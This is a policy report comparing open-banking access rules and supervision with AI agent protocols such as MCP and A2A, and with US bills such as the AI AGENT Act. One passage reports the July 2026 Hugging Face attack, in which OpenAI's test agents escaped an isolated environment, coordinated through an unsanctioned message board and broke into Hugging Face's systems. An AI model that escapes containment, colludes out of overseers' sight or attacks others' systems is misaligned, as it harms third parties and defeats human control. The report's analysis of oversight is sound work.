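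JPMorgan's case rested partly on its traffic records. Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan's Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025) reports that the bank received 1.89 billion outside requests in June 2025 and that customers initiated only 13% of them. An employee complained in a memo that aggregators were fetching data several times a day even when customers weren't using the app. According to bank figures reported by Payments Dive, monthly requests had doubled since 2023 to two billion, and some aggregators were collecting up to 50% more information than their clients needed.

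These numbers come from a party to a price dispute. A request without a customer present can also be legitimate, such as when an app warns someone that their balance is low. But the figures show that the operator of an interface can detect automated traffic on a large scale and notice when outsiders take more than they need.

Almost all aggregators and other technology companies refused to negotiate at first. In September 2025, Plaid agreed to pay JPMorgan an undisclosed sum. Analysts quoted in Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan-Plaid Data Fee Deal Shifts Open Banking Battlefield* (2025) expected other firms to agree to pay too, and thought the CFPB would find it hard to ban fees that companies were already paying. Other aggregators followed, and by April 2026 JPMorgan had agreements covering all the aggregator traffic on its APIs, according to a spokesperson cited in American Banker's *On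 the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026).

JPMorganChase's *Open banking should be built on trust* puts the average price at a quarter of a cent per data pull by an aggregator. If each of the two billion monthly requests counted as one pull, aggregators would pay about $60 million a year, a fifth of what the first price list might have cost Plaid alone. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the bank either lowered its prices a lot or started with a very high offer.

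Banks have a reasonable argument for charging firms to use the interface. They pay to build and protect it, and a firm that can make unlimited free requests has little reason to make fewer. For AI agents, which can repeat a request thousands of times without anyone noticing, a small charge might work better than a fixed cap. The argument against charging is also reasonable, because a bank that sets the price can make a rival's product unprofitable. Laura Huntley, a consultant quoted by Bloomberg Government, warned that high fees would keep out smaller firms in particular.

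The contracts cover more than price. Consumer Finance Monitor describes American data-access agreements that settle liability, what insurance the recipient needs and whether the bank may audit the recipient. Audits could show a bank what happens to data after it leaves the interface, which access logs cannot. But Payment Expert's *JPMorgan Chase to charge fintechs for customer data access* (2025) points out that setting rules by contract gives the largest banks a powerful position. The public also has no say in the terms and may never see them.

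### Evidence on entry and credit

High usage does not prove that a mandate increased competition, because usage might have grown anyway. The number of new firms is also an uncertain measure of competition. The count of outside firms active in the EU and UK had passed 4,500 by December 2024, but it may count the same firm once for each country it entered. Most of these firms operated across borders under rules that let a firm licensed in one EU country serve the others.

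A study by Babina and others, summarised by Eroglu and colleagues, comes closer to isolating the effect of policy. It is a staggered event study of 21 jurisdictions that adopted open-banking policies at different times, which means it compares each jurisdiction's figures before and after its own adoption date. The differences in timing help separate the effect of the policy from a worldwide boom in technology investment. Venture capital funding for financial technology firms rose significantly in the year after adoption, in both the amount invested and the number of deals.

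This is fairly good evidence that investors responded to the policies, but weaker evidence that customers benefited, since investors may back firms that later fail. Governments may also have been more likely to act where the industry was already about to grow, and the method cannot fully rule that out.

The same study found that small UK businesses formed new borrowing relationships with non-bank lenders. The gains were larger for businesses that had already been able to borrow than for those shut out of credit. This result comes from a separate UK scheme, Commercial Credit Data Sharing, under which large banks pass small businesses' account data to credit reference agencies. It supports the view that shared data helps lenders compete, but it is weak evidence about the effects of the API mandate.

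One study reviewed by Eroglu and colleagues found that when people whom lenders considered risky gained control over their payment data, they shared it more often. More of them got loans, at lower interest rates, and fewer defaulted. Investors seem to expect such policies to hurt banks, perhaps by increasing competition or compliance costs. Among more than 3,400 banks in a group of large economies, share prices typically fell around the dates of open-finance announcements.

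Theory gives some reasons for caution about open-banking mandates. In one model, borrowers can end up worse off if a mandate gives technology firms too large an advantage over banks. In another, competition in lending increases but payments become more expensive. The firms that mandates are supposed to help are also divided. In a 2025 survey by the World Economic Forum and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 29% of financial technology firms called open-banking frameworks effective and 24% called them ineffective.

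The UK's original concern was that too few people changed banks. More than 11 million switches have since gone through the Current Account Switch Service, but that service is formally separate from open banking, so the total is not evidence that the API mandate made people more willing to move.

### Fraud, refusals and sanctions

These studies measure investment, lending, loan defaults and share prices, but not whether an interface made misconduct easier to catch. Eroglu and colleagues compare usage and competition across countries, but not rates of fraud, data breaches, wrongful refusals or penalties. National authorities may well hold such figures for their own systems, but nobody can say which design is best for supervising outside firms without comparing those figures using common definitions.

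During the fee dispute, JPMorgan said that fraud claims were 69% higher on transactions linked to aggregators than on those through its traditional channels, according to *JPMorgan says fintech middlemen massively taxing bank systems*, an article on the news site Yellow. The bank had an interest in making aggregators look risky. Customers who link their accounts to payment apps and cryptocurrency exchanges may also face more fraud for reasons unrelated to how the data travels. A fair test would compare similar customers making similar payments, some through an API and others by different routes.

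The UK's published total of 24 billion requests counts only successful ones, so it leaves out those that banks refused. An overseer of AI agents would most want to know about the refusals. A high refusal rate might mean that banks were stopping bad requests, or that they were obstructing rivals. To tell which, someone has to record the reason for each refusal and check a sample. The EU's new regulation, which requires refusals to be reported to the regulator, could eventually supply some of that evidence.

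Brexit showed, by accident, that authorities can remove many firms from an open-banking system at once. When the transition period ended on 31 December 2020, UK firms lost the EU digital certificates they had used to identify themselves to banks. Eroglu and colleagues note that the number of active outside firms in the EU and UK dropped that month. Removing these firms was much easier than cutting off an AI agent in the middle of an incident would be, because everyone had known the date well in advance and the firms had done nothing wrong.

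Legal doubt about the American open-banking rule left it without sanctions. After the court order, the federal regulator could no longer use the rule to penalise a bank for refusing access or an outside firm for misusing data. Banks and aggregators still kept their APIs running, because both had commercial reasons to do so.

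## The protocols AI agents use and what they leave out

AI agents already have shared interfaces, called agent protocols, which companies adopted without a legal mandate. These protocols specify how agents reach tools, services, payments or other agents, which saves a developer from writing new code for every airline or shop. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools, such as an airline's booking system. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand work to another.

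Much of what open-banking supervisors rely on is optional or missing in these protocols, whose designers mainly wanted software from different companies to work together. The protocols still look like a natural starting point for a mandated interface.

### Booking a trip

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight from London to Lisbon and a hotel for three nights. The airline runs an MCP server, a program that offers the airline's functions to agents as "tools". The agent's software requests a list of the tools and receives each one's name, description and required inputs. One tool might search for flights and another book them. The language model then selects a tool based on the descriptions.

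The agent then sends a search request, which is roughly "request number 2, call the tool 'search flights', from London, to Lisbon, on 14 May". The message also gives the protocol version and the features that the agent's software supports. The server replies under the same number with a list of flights. If the date has already passed, the server can return an error that the model can read and use to correct the request. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives almost exactly this example. If the airline needs more information, such as the passenger's name, it asks in the reply, and the agent's software repeats the request with the answer.

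For the hotel, the agent uses A2A to contact a travel company's agent. It first reads the company's "agent card", a file at a fixed web address that gives the agent's name, its skills and the way to log in. The user's agent then sends a message asking for three nights in Lisbon, and the travel company's agent opens a task and gives it an ID. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) lists nine possible states for a task, including working, completed, and waiting for more input or for authorisation. The travel company's agent returns the result, here a booking confirmation, as an "artifact".

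When a user's agent asks a travel company's agent to find a hotel, it is not told which model, tools or plan the other agent used. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes this opacity a guiding principle so that companies can cooperate without exposing their systems. An overseer watching the exchange would see the request and the result but not how the travel company's agent chose the hotel. That agent may also have used the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to query booking systems or passed part of the work to a third agent.

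Paying for the trip may involve another protocol, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). It extends MCP, A2A and the Universal Commerce Protocol, which covers shopping more broadly. The user signs a record of what the agent may buy, and the shop can keep the record as evidence in case of a dispute.

| Protocol | Purpose | Author | Present steward | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connects agents to tools and data | Anthropic | Agentic AI Foundation | Revision of 28 July 2026 |
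| A2A | Lets one agent delegate a task to another | Google | Agentic AI Foundation | 1.0 (March 2026), updated to 1.0.1 in May |
| AP2 | Shows that a user authorised an agent's purchase | Google | None named in its overview | None given in its overview |
| ERC-8004 | Records agents' identities and reputations on a blockchain | Ethereum community | Ethereum community | Draft since August 2025 |

### Identity and authorisation

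The specifications use "must" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options. Many provisions that would help an overseer are only recommendations.

Under MCP, an agent's software should give its name and version with every request, but its developer can turn this off, and the protocol does not verify the information. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) tells services not to rely on it for security decisions. For example, an airline that blocked a troublesome agent by name would stop it only if it gave its real name.

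An airline that requires authorisation learns somewhat more. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the agent's software to have an identifier before it can request a token. This identifier can be a web address where the software publishes a description of itself for the airline's system to fetch and check. But no one has to have examined the company behind that address. In UK open banking, by contrast, an app's identifier can be traced to a firm on the FCA Register.

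A2A provides a card for the agent that receives work, but its messages do not identify the sending agent or the user, according to A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*. The sender gets its credentials outside the protocol and puts them in the web request's header. Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists signature verification for cards among that version's additions. A signature shows who signed the card and that nobody has altered it since. It does not prove that the agent is safe or reliable, as *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out. Separate schemes such as Web Bot Auth, which lets automated visitors sign their web requests, may fill part of the gap in identifying senders.

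Authorisation is optional in MCP. An airline can run a server that accepts requests from anyone, or it can agree on its own login scheme with the agent's developer. If it follows the specification, it uses OAuth 2.1, an update of the standard behind open banking. Once the user approves, the agent receives an access token that works at only one MCP server. But these are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who copies them, unlike the certificate-bound tokens of UK open banking.

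MCP's handling of permissions may suit agents better than open banking's, because an agent does not have to request every permission at the start. An MCP server can tell the agent which scopes an operation needs, and the agent should request only those. A user could therefore let the agent search for flights and approve booking only when it is ready to book. Agentic AI Foundation notes that agents' tasks may run for a long time and need extra privileges partway through, whereas OAuth deployments have often assumed short interactions. However, an agent that asks for a new scope should also ask again for those it already had, so its permissions tend to grow over a long task, and the user may get used to clicking "approve".

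A2A is stricter than MCP in one respect, because its servers must reject requests with missing or invalid credentials. They must also refuse a client that lacks permission for what it requests, but each service defines its own permissions.

Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers must control access to their tools and limit how often agents call them. The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. That safeguard is in the agent's software, so a company running an MCP server, such as an airline, cannot see whether anyone was given the chance to refuse.

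### Records and withdrawal of access

The companies at each end of an interaction largely decide what records an agent leaves. Under MCP, the agent's software should log its tool use for audit, but the protocol sets no standard format or retention period for the log and gives no one else a right to see it. Agentic Portal's *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* recommends that both sides log the task's ID and the identifiers that link related messages.

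The July 2026 revision of MCP made bookings harder to reconstruct in one way. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the revision removed sessions, which had grouped an agent's requests together. A server must not treat two requests as related just because they arrived over the same connection. To link the search to the booking, an investigator would need something that appears in both requests, such as a token, a basket number or an optional tracing identifier. The revision also began to phase out MCP's own logging feature in favour of OpenTelemetry, a general-purpose system for collecting records from software.

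The same revision made web requests easier to filter by requiring them to carry certain details in their headers, where a company's firewall can read them without opening the message. An employer could use this to let its agents search for flights but not book them. An airline can also have selected inputs, such as the destination, copied into the headers. Because intermediaries can read headers, the specification advises against putting passwords or personal data there.

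Neither protocol does much to help cut off an agent. An MCP server must refuse an expired or invalid token, but the authorisation rules set out no procedure for withdrawing a token early and don't cover how the server that issues tokens works. The airline can build revocation into that server, but that wouldn't stop the agent at the hotel, because the airline and hotel share no directory like the one UK banks can check.

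A2A lets an agent ask to cancel a task it has delegated, but the request can fail. For example, a hotel may already have confirmed a room booking. Cancelling a task does not revoke the agent's credentials. The agent obtained those outside A2A, so someone has to revoke them outside it too.

### Stewards and standards bodies

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation in 2025. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. MCP's blog presents the move as a way to keep control of the protocol neutral between companies (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Volunteers and company employees can propose changes, and a team of maintainers runs the project. The project formalised this governance structure, including its working groups, in November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

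Google released A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. According to Ghumare, the founding organisations included Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, and A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation a year later. More than 150 organisations now support A2A.

These protocols spread quickly without a mandate. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's development kits passed 400 million downloads a month, four times the number at the start of the year. This is good evidence of developer interest but a poor measure of how many people use agents or what those agents do, because automated systems can download the same kit many times.

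Older standards bodies supply many of the components. The Internet Engineering Task Force maintains OAuth, and the World Wide Web Consortium defined the format for tracing identifiers. Their standards are voluntary too, unless a law or contract makes them binding.

In the United States, two centres at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have begun work on agents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper with five focus areas. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) classed the concept paper as "directional" because it gave no guidance on how to implement its ideas. NIST can convene companies and publish voluntary guidance, but it does not license agents or inspect the firms that run them.

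### A score for governance

In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (June 2026), Kang and Diponegoro tried to measure what agent protocols leave out by asking whether five of them could support groups of agents that make decisions together. Their example is a company that wants five agents to decide whether a proposed computer system meets the company's compliance rules.

The study judged each protocol on six dimensions:

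- membership: admitting agents to a group, removing them and giving them roles
- deliberation: exchanging arguments and challenges in a structured way
- voting: combining the agents' positions into a decision
- dissent preservation: keeping minority views in the record
- human escalation: passing a decision to a person under set conditions
- audit and replay: keeping a log that shows tampering and lets someone reconstruct the decision

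Each protocol received two points for every dimension its specification fully supported and one for every dimension it partially supported, for a maximum of 12. MCP and A2A scored 1 each, and IBM's protocol scored 2. ERC-8004 also scored 2, partly because a blockchain keeps a record that is hard to alter. The Agent Network Protocol, which routes messages between agents, scored 0. No protocol fully supported any dimension, and none partially supported voting, dissent preservation or human escalation.

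These scores make the protocols look worse for overseeing agents from outside than they are, partly because they count features such as voting and recording dissent, which a user booking a flight does not need. On the three dimensions closest to outside oversight (membership, human escalation and audit), MCP and A2A would each score 1 out of 6 and ERC-8004 would score 2. Those scores are still low, but the definitions of these dimensions don't fully fit outside oversight either. For example, "membership" means joining a group that makes decisions, so MCP gets no credit for letting a service use OAuth to admit or refuse an agent.

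Some of the scores are also debatable. MCP received its single point for audit partly because its sessions kept a record of the connection, but the July revision removed sessions. A2A received nothing for audit, although its tasks have IDs, states and a message history. Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that "partial" is a matter of judgement and that the protocols change quickly.

A more basic limit is that the study scored only what a specification contains, not what companies build on top of it. By that test, the UK's open-banking standard would also do poorly on audit, because the banks' duty to keep records comes from law and regulation, not the standard. A specification can also make a system look safer than it is if developers ignore its recommendations. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 45.6% of organisations used shared keys for their agents, which makes it hard to tell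 which agent made a request.

### Licences, directories and supervisors

The largest differences from open banking are in the institutions around the interface. No one needs a licence like the FCA's to write an agent that uses MCP. With A2A, each company publishes its own agent card. Private registries exist, but no common directory determines which agents may take part. The Agentic AI Foundation maintains the text of the protocols but does not supervise the companies that use them. If an agent repeatedly books the wrong flight, the airline has no equivalent of the FCA to report it to.

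Services also have far more discretion than banks. An airline can decline to offer an MCP server, admit only its partners' agents, or close the server at any time. An agent can also use the airline's website instead. The protocols do not require services to give agents access or agents to use the protocols, so wide adoption does not by itself provide the coverage an overseer would need.

Defenders of the protocols can reply that licences and supervision belong in other layers. OAuth doesn't license banking apps either, and UK open banking works because law, a directory and a regulator support it. A protocol with built-in rules on who is liable for a mistaken booking would probably suit some countries and not others.

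Companies are already building some of these layers for themselves. An MCP extension lets an employer manage its staff's access to MCP servers through the system that handles their other logins. Kang and Diponegoro describe an Amazon product for running agents that includes a registry, access rules and audit logs. Such systems work well when one organisation controls the agents, but they help less when an airline receives a request from a stranger's agent. Payments are an exception, because the airline and the user's bank already belong to payment networks with their own rules on fraud and disputes. AP2 is designed to give those networks evidence about who approved a purchase and leaves them to assign liability.

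*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues for a separate legal layer. It points out that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the authority to delegate the task. It proposes an independent registry that ties each AI system to an identified person or company, with machine-readable legal terms that software checks as the agent acts. The distinction between technical and legal authority is sound, but the proposal is largely untested. The paper's open questions include the registry's governance and evidence that the system works, and its stated limits include agents outside the registry.

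Pointing to other layers seems a correct defence of MCP and A2A, but it does not show that anyone will build those layers for agents and services with no prior relationship. A regulator could fill that gap without replacing the protocols. A mandate could tighten MCP much as FAPI tightened OAuth, by requiring authorisation, tying tokens to their holders and specifying what each side must log. The regulator would still have to decide who may join the register and who can remove members.

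## Laws and bills that would require services to admit agents

In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed a discussion draft of the U.S. Senate bill *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), which would require large online platforms to admit AI agents. Customers could choose an agent to shop or manage their accounts, which would in effect extend open banking to shops and social networks. The draft would also create a public register of agents, and their providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law.

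The bill's main aim is competition, as it was with open banking. Senator Mark Warner's office warned in *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026) that dominant platforms could otherwise shut out rival agents or steer customers towards their own products. The office also argued that a way to validate trustworthy agents would make users and platforms safer. Oversight is therefore a stated but secondary aim of the bill, whereas it hardly figured among governments' reasons for open banking.

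Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. The U.S. Senate's record lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the introduced bill has the same main parts as the draft: a right to use an agent, an interface duty, duties on agents, and registration. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), a booklet that Warner's office published in July, lists the same five aims as the June release.

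The bill looks unlikely to pass. Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, reported in September that AI bills had gained little traction in this Congress, which ends in early January 2027. Any bill not passed by then lapses, and a senator would have to reintroduce it. The June draft is still worth reading closely because it shows what lawmakers have to decide when they write an access duty for agents.

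### Which platforms and which agents

The interface duty would apply to a "large online platform", meaning a product, app or service with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Such a platform could be a social network, a shop, a personal-finance service or an AI service, so a very popular chatbot might have to admit other companies' agents. This partly answers the complaint that open-banking rules make banks share data with technology firms that share nothing in return.

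An independent hotel or a small online shop would not have to admit anyone. The draft defines neither "customer" nor "subscriber", so it is unclear whether someone who uses a free search engine without an account counts as a customer.

Each covered platform would have to maintain interfaces through which a user's agent can manage purchases, posts, other online interactions and account settings "on the same terms as a user". The agent would have no greater rights than the user. A platform that connects its own shopping assistant to its shop would have to offer competing agents a functionally equivalent connection. The platform would also have to publish documentation, give notice of changes that affect agents, and avoid changes that unreasonably undermine their access.

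The Senate draft calls a qualifying agent a "custodial user agent". The user must have expressly authorised it to deal with a platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Under the draft, a provider is any entity that operates or offers such agents, including a person who runs one solely for their own use. Someone running an agent on a home laptop could therefore register with the FTC and use the platform's interface like any company. UK open banking has no obvious way to admit such an agent.

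### Registration and certification

A provider must register before any of its agents uses an interface. The FTC may let providers register by declaring that they comply (self-attestation). The FTC or a certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. Because the draft requires registration for access but not a successful evaluation, an agent could perhaps operate for almost six months before anyone examined it. In UK open banking, by contrast, the FCA assesses a firm before listing it.

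The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, says registration is meant to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones. Its example is "This Is Your Digital Life", a personality quiz that supplied Facebook users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Self-attestation looks weak against that kind of app, since a dishonest developer can make the same declaration as an honest one, but it would still attach a name to the agent and make a false declaration easier to punish.

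The FTC could recognise independent certification bodies that publish standards for agents and check them periodically. A certified agent would have a "rebuttable presumption" of compliance, so anyone accusing it of breaking its duties would have to produce evidence to overcome that presumption. No single agent provider or platform could own or control a certification body or supply most of its revenue. A body could still earn all its income from agent providers as a group, and one that failed too many of them might lose business to a more lenient body.

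The FTC would also set rules for deregistering a provider if it or its agents breach their duties. CyberScoop reads the draft as letting the FTC remove violators from its register but not bar platforms from dealing with them. That seems right, since platforms "may" turn away an unregistered agent but need not. A deregistered provider would break the law by continuing to use the interface. Even so, stopping an agent everywhere would require every platform to check the register and choose to turn the agent away.

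### Fees, limits and refusals

Platforms could charge agents that exceed reasonable limits on the frequency, nature and volume of requests. Warner's section-by-section summary gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour. Fees and limits must be roughly proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access, and platforms must announce them. A provider that thinks a fee is unreasonable can ask the FTC to review it. This process is more open than the private contracts that set JPMorgan's prices for aggregators while the federal open-banking rule, section 1033, was in doubt.

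Under one provision, a platform may deny access if the provider has not registered, if the agent "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", or if the customer has withdrawn consent. Under another, it may deny access to an agent that fails the platform's privacy and security standards. Those standards must be reasonably necessary to address a threat, and the platform must file them with the FTC, which publishes them.

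Suppose a registered agent starts trying leaked passwords on a shopping site. The site can cut the agent off under its security standards without waiting for the behaviour to count as "repeated". It must then send the FTC a report on the reasons and explain the failure to the provider, which has 14 days to fix the problem. The draft puts the number 14 in square brackets, which usually mark a figure still under discussion. The site may keep the agent out during this period, but the draft does not specify what happens if the provider hasn't fixed the problem by the end of it.

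The provider can appeal to the FTC, which may restore access if the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the platform submitted. The reports on refusals become public, without personal or commercially sensitive details. These reports would fill a gap, since the UK's published open-banking totals include only successful requests.

The requirements to report and explain a refusal, allow time to fix the problem and face an appeal apply only to refusals under the security standards. A platform could therefore avoid scrutiny by citing repeated fraud instead, although the provider could still file a general complaint with the FTC. Lawmakers could close this gap by applying the same reporting rule to every refusal.

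### Duties to the user and to everyone else

Agents would owe their users duties like those of a trustee or lawyer. An agent would have to protect the user's data, follow the user's instructions and reasonable expectations, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It could not benefit itself at the user's expense or cause the user foreseeable harm. It could use data only as reasonably necessary for the service, and not for advertising or profiling. Users could not waive these duties, even by accepting terms of service.

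Another duty applies when one agent delegates to another, as in the Lisbon hotel booking. Under the Senate draft, an agent may transfer its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and the recipient then owes the user the same duties. A travel company's agent would struggle to meet those duties while also trying to sell its own company's rooms. Asking that agent for a price probably transfers no authority, but once it books something, it could be hard to tell whether authority has been transferred.

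All these duties protect the user. A user might tell an agent to buy hundreds of concert tickets for resale, against the ticket site's rules, and the agent could do so while being loyal and careful. The FTC can deregister a provider only for breaching duties owed to users, so the provider might well stay on the register. The ticket site could block the agent if the conduct counted as repeated malicious activity. The draft leaves harm to businesses and government from "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake" to an interagency working group, which would develop proposals.

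The bill also does not establish who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The bill does not divide the loss among the user, the hotel, the platform and the agent's provider, or specify when an agent can legally bind its user to a contract. It is clearer about fines, because the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation.

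### An access duty without a clear use duty

The bill creates an access duty but has no equivalent of the EU's use duty for payment firms. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and acts on the platform as the user. Instead, the bill provides a separate access route for agents and attaches the security requirements to it.

The definition of a custodial user agent widens this gap because it requires the agent to deal with the platform transparently. The provider of an agent that poses as a person could argue that the agent falls outside the definition and that the provider therefore owes none of the duties. A court might reject that argument, but a well-drafted law would apply its duties to any agent acting for a user and give the right of access only to those that register.

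Providers would have good reasons to use the interface, including a legal right of entry and advance notice of changes. But a company that earns its money from advertising would lose much of the value of its users' data by registering. It might prefer to have its agents use the pages made for people and risk the platform blocking it or suing it over the terms of use.

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 shows a further limit. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, announced that a swarm of agents had broken into part of its systems. OpenAI then disclosed that the agents were its own and had escaped a supposedly isolated test environment. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had carried out the attack. Warner introduced the bill on the day of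 OpenAI's disclosure and cited the incident as a reason to pass it.

The AI AGENT Act would probably not have prevented that attack, because the agents were not shopping for a consumer and they exploited software flaws instead of asking for admission. Davis Wright Tremaine sees the incident as an argument for the bill's auditable records and for letting platforms revoke access. The firm also says mandated access could expand a platform's "attack surface", the set of places where an intruder can try to get in.

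### Who receives the records

The draft requires an agent to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request, but it does not require the agent to send them to the platform or the FTC. The FTC would learn from platforms about suspected security violations and some refusals, and it could use its ordinary investigative powers to seek records.

Those records may no longer exist, because the draft sets no minimum retention period and the agent need not produce any that the user has told it to delete. Deletion is a sensible privacy right for honest users, but it also gives a user who is committing fraud an easy way to destroy evidence. The platform may have its own logs, but the draft does not require it to keep logs of each agent's actions. A short compulsory retention period, with access only for an investigation, would solve most of this but somewhat reduce privacy.

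### NIST's task and the definition of an open protocol

Within 180 days of enactment, NIST would have to identify open protocols that make popular online services more accessible to agents, or publish model standards if none exist. Its list covers messaging, social media, online shopping, personal finance and AI services. It also covers "verifiable delegation", the means of proving that a user has authorised an agent. For this, NIST must find or write standards for four things:

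- credentials that are limited in scope and that the user can revoke
- verification of an agent's identity and registration status
- communicating a revocation and putting it into effect in real time
- auditable records of what agents do for users

These are most of the functions that MCP and A2A leave optional or omit, so the task is well chosen. But NIST's deadline is very short, given that its work on agent identity has so far produced a concept paper. Platforms would have to disclose their interface documentation within 120 days, two months before NIST's deadline. The draft also doesn't require platforms to adopt what NIST identifies. Unless the FTC required this in its regulations, each platform could offer a different interface, much as European banks did under PSD2.

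The definition of "open protocol" covers a free public standard that enables data exchange "between large online platforms" and governs how those platforms communicate "with each other". Read literally, it excludes both MCP and A2A, even though each can carry traffic between a user's agent and a platform.

The wording would suit a law that lets people on one social network exchange messages with people on another. It may be left over from Warner's earlier work on social media, since the U.S. Senate bill *ACCESS Act of 2025* (2025) has almost the same long title, which is about promoting competition and reducing switching costs. The wording would probably do little harm, because NIST could conclude that no "open protocol" exists and publish model standards instead. But it might then spend its 180 days rewriting protocols that companies already use. Adding "and custodial user agents" to the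 definition would fix the problem.

### Goodman's criticisms

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman supports the draft's aims but doubts that anyone can yet build what it requires. Even a well-meaning provider may not fully control its agent, and errors can compound over a long task. Goodman considers it reasonable to demand records of an agent's goals and how it carried them out, since these might show that it was secretly working for the platform. But a model's written reasoning is not a reliable account of why it acted, and when several agents interact, it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to one of them.

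The text requires records of "actions taken", but not of the reasons for them. Software can log that an agent searched for shoes, compared four pairs and bought the second. A log of one purchase can't prove disloyalty, but logs of thousands could show that an agent keeps choosing sellers who pay its provider.

The same reply helps with Goodman's objection about fiduciary duty. Shoppers weigh price and quality against concerns such as status and ethics, and often can't state the balance in advance. An agent has to guess that balance, and an honest mistake may look the same as self-dealing. The draft attributes violations to a provider when there is a "pattern or practice" of them. Self-dealing should repeatedly favour the provider, while honest mistakes should show no such consistency. The test is therefore better suited to aggregate evidence than to a single disputed purchase, and is less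 help to an individual user who has to prove a breach.

Goodman thinks a law can work even if the technology it needs doesn't exist yet, because it can push companies and standards bodies to develop that technology if the government has the capacity to follow through. This reliance on government raises the objection that an administration could use the register to favour some agent providers over others. The FTC is more exposed to political pressure after *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), in which the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

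Self-attestation and private certification would reduce the FTC's discretion over who can register, which offers some protection against a biased regulator even though both look weak as safeguards against dishonest providers. The FTC would still decide deregistrations and appeals. The draft lets providers appeal a platform's refusal but sets out no appeal against deregistration, so deregistered providers would have to rely on the FTC's own procedures and the courts.

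The bill's wording extends beyond commerce, although Goodman describes it as confined to commerce. It would let agents manage "user-generated content", and NIST's task includes messaging and social media. A bill limited to commerce would avoid the hardest free-speech questions but leave platforms free to favour some communications over others. Under the broader wording, platforms might raise free-speech objections, particularly if an agent filtered or rearranged what its user saw.

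### The Digital Markets Act

The EU already has an access law for large technology companies, the Digital Markets Act (DMA). It imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies that the European Commission designates because businesses depend on their services to reach customers. Goodman sees the AI AGENT Act as taking the same approach and warns that it will run into difficulties, since the DMA's interoperability rules have been hard to enforce against Apple and Meta.

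The EU's Digital Markets Act does not give users a general right to send an agent into a gatekeeper's service. It requires gatekeepers to let users authorise an outside firm to receive their data continuously, which resembles the account-reading half of open banking. It also requires gatekeepers to let outside developers use the same operating system features as the gatekeepers' own services. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must apply this second duty to Android features used by its AI services, such as Gemini, and planned to finish within six months. This access could help a rival assistant work on a phone, but it would not oblige a shop or an airline to let the assistant buy anything.

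The two measures also differ in that Warner's draft would put agent providers on a register and impose duties on them, while the DMA regulates gatekeepers. Gatekeepers may take proportionate measures to protect their systems, but the DMA does not create a directory of agents or a shared means of removing one. An overseer can use the DMA to get agents access to services, but other laws have to govern the agents once they are admitted.

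### American bills that seek control without access

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026, also in response to the Hugging Face attack. It would give NIST a year to publish standards for organisations that have agents on their computer systems. According to Sabin, the standards would cover a continuous, machine-readable inventory of all agents, ways to verify what the agents do, and tamper-proof logs. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, from Gottheimer's office, adds that organisations should verify who built and operates each agent without simply trusting the vendor. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) lists shutting down dangerous agents as another aim.

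The bill addresses agents from the network owner's perspective. An employer could use the standards to find an agent that an employee had installed without permission, which an outside shop's interface would never reveal. The standards would help the shop less, because a visiting agent runs on someone else's computer and may look like an ordinary customer. The reported proposals would not require the shop to admit the agent.

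The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. The bill would push federal contractors bidding for new work to meet them, and the government's cybersecurity agency would help ensure that civilian agencies applied them. Government purchasing can spread a standard well beyond government because suppliers often prefer to build one version of a product. But it would have little effect on an individual or a small foreign firm that never bids for a federal contract.

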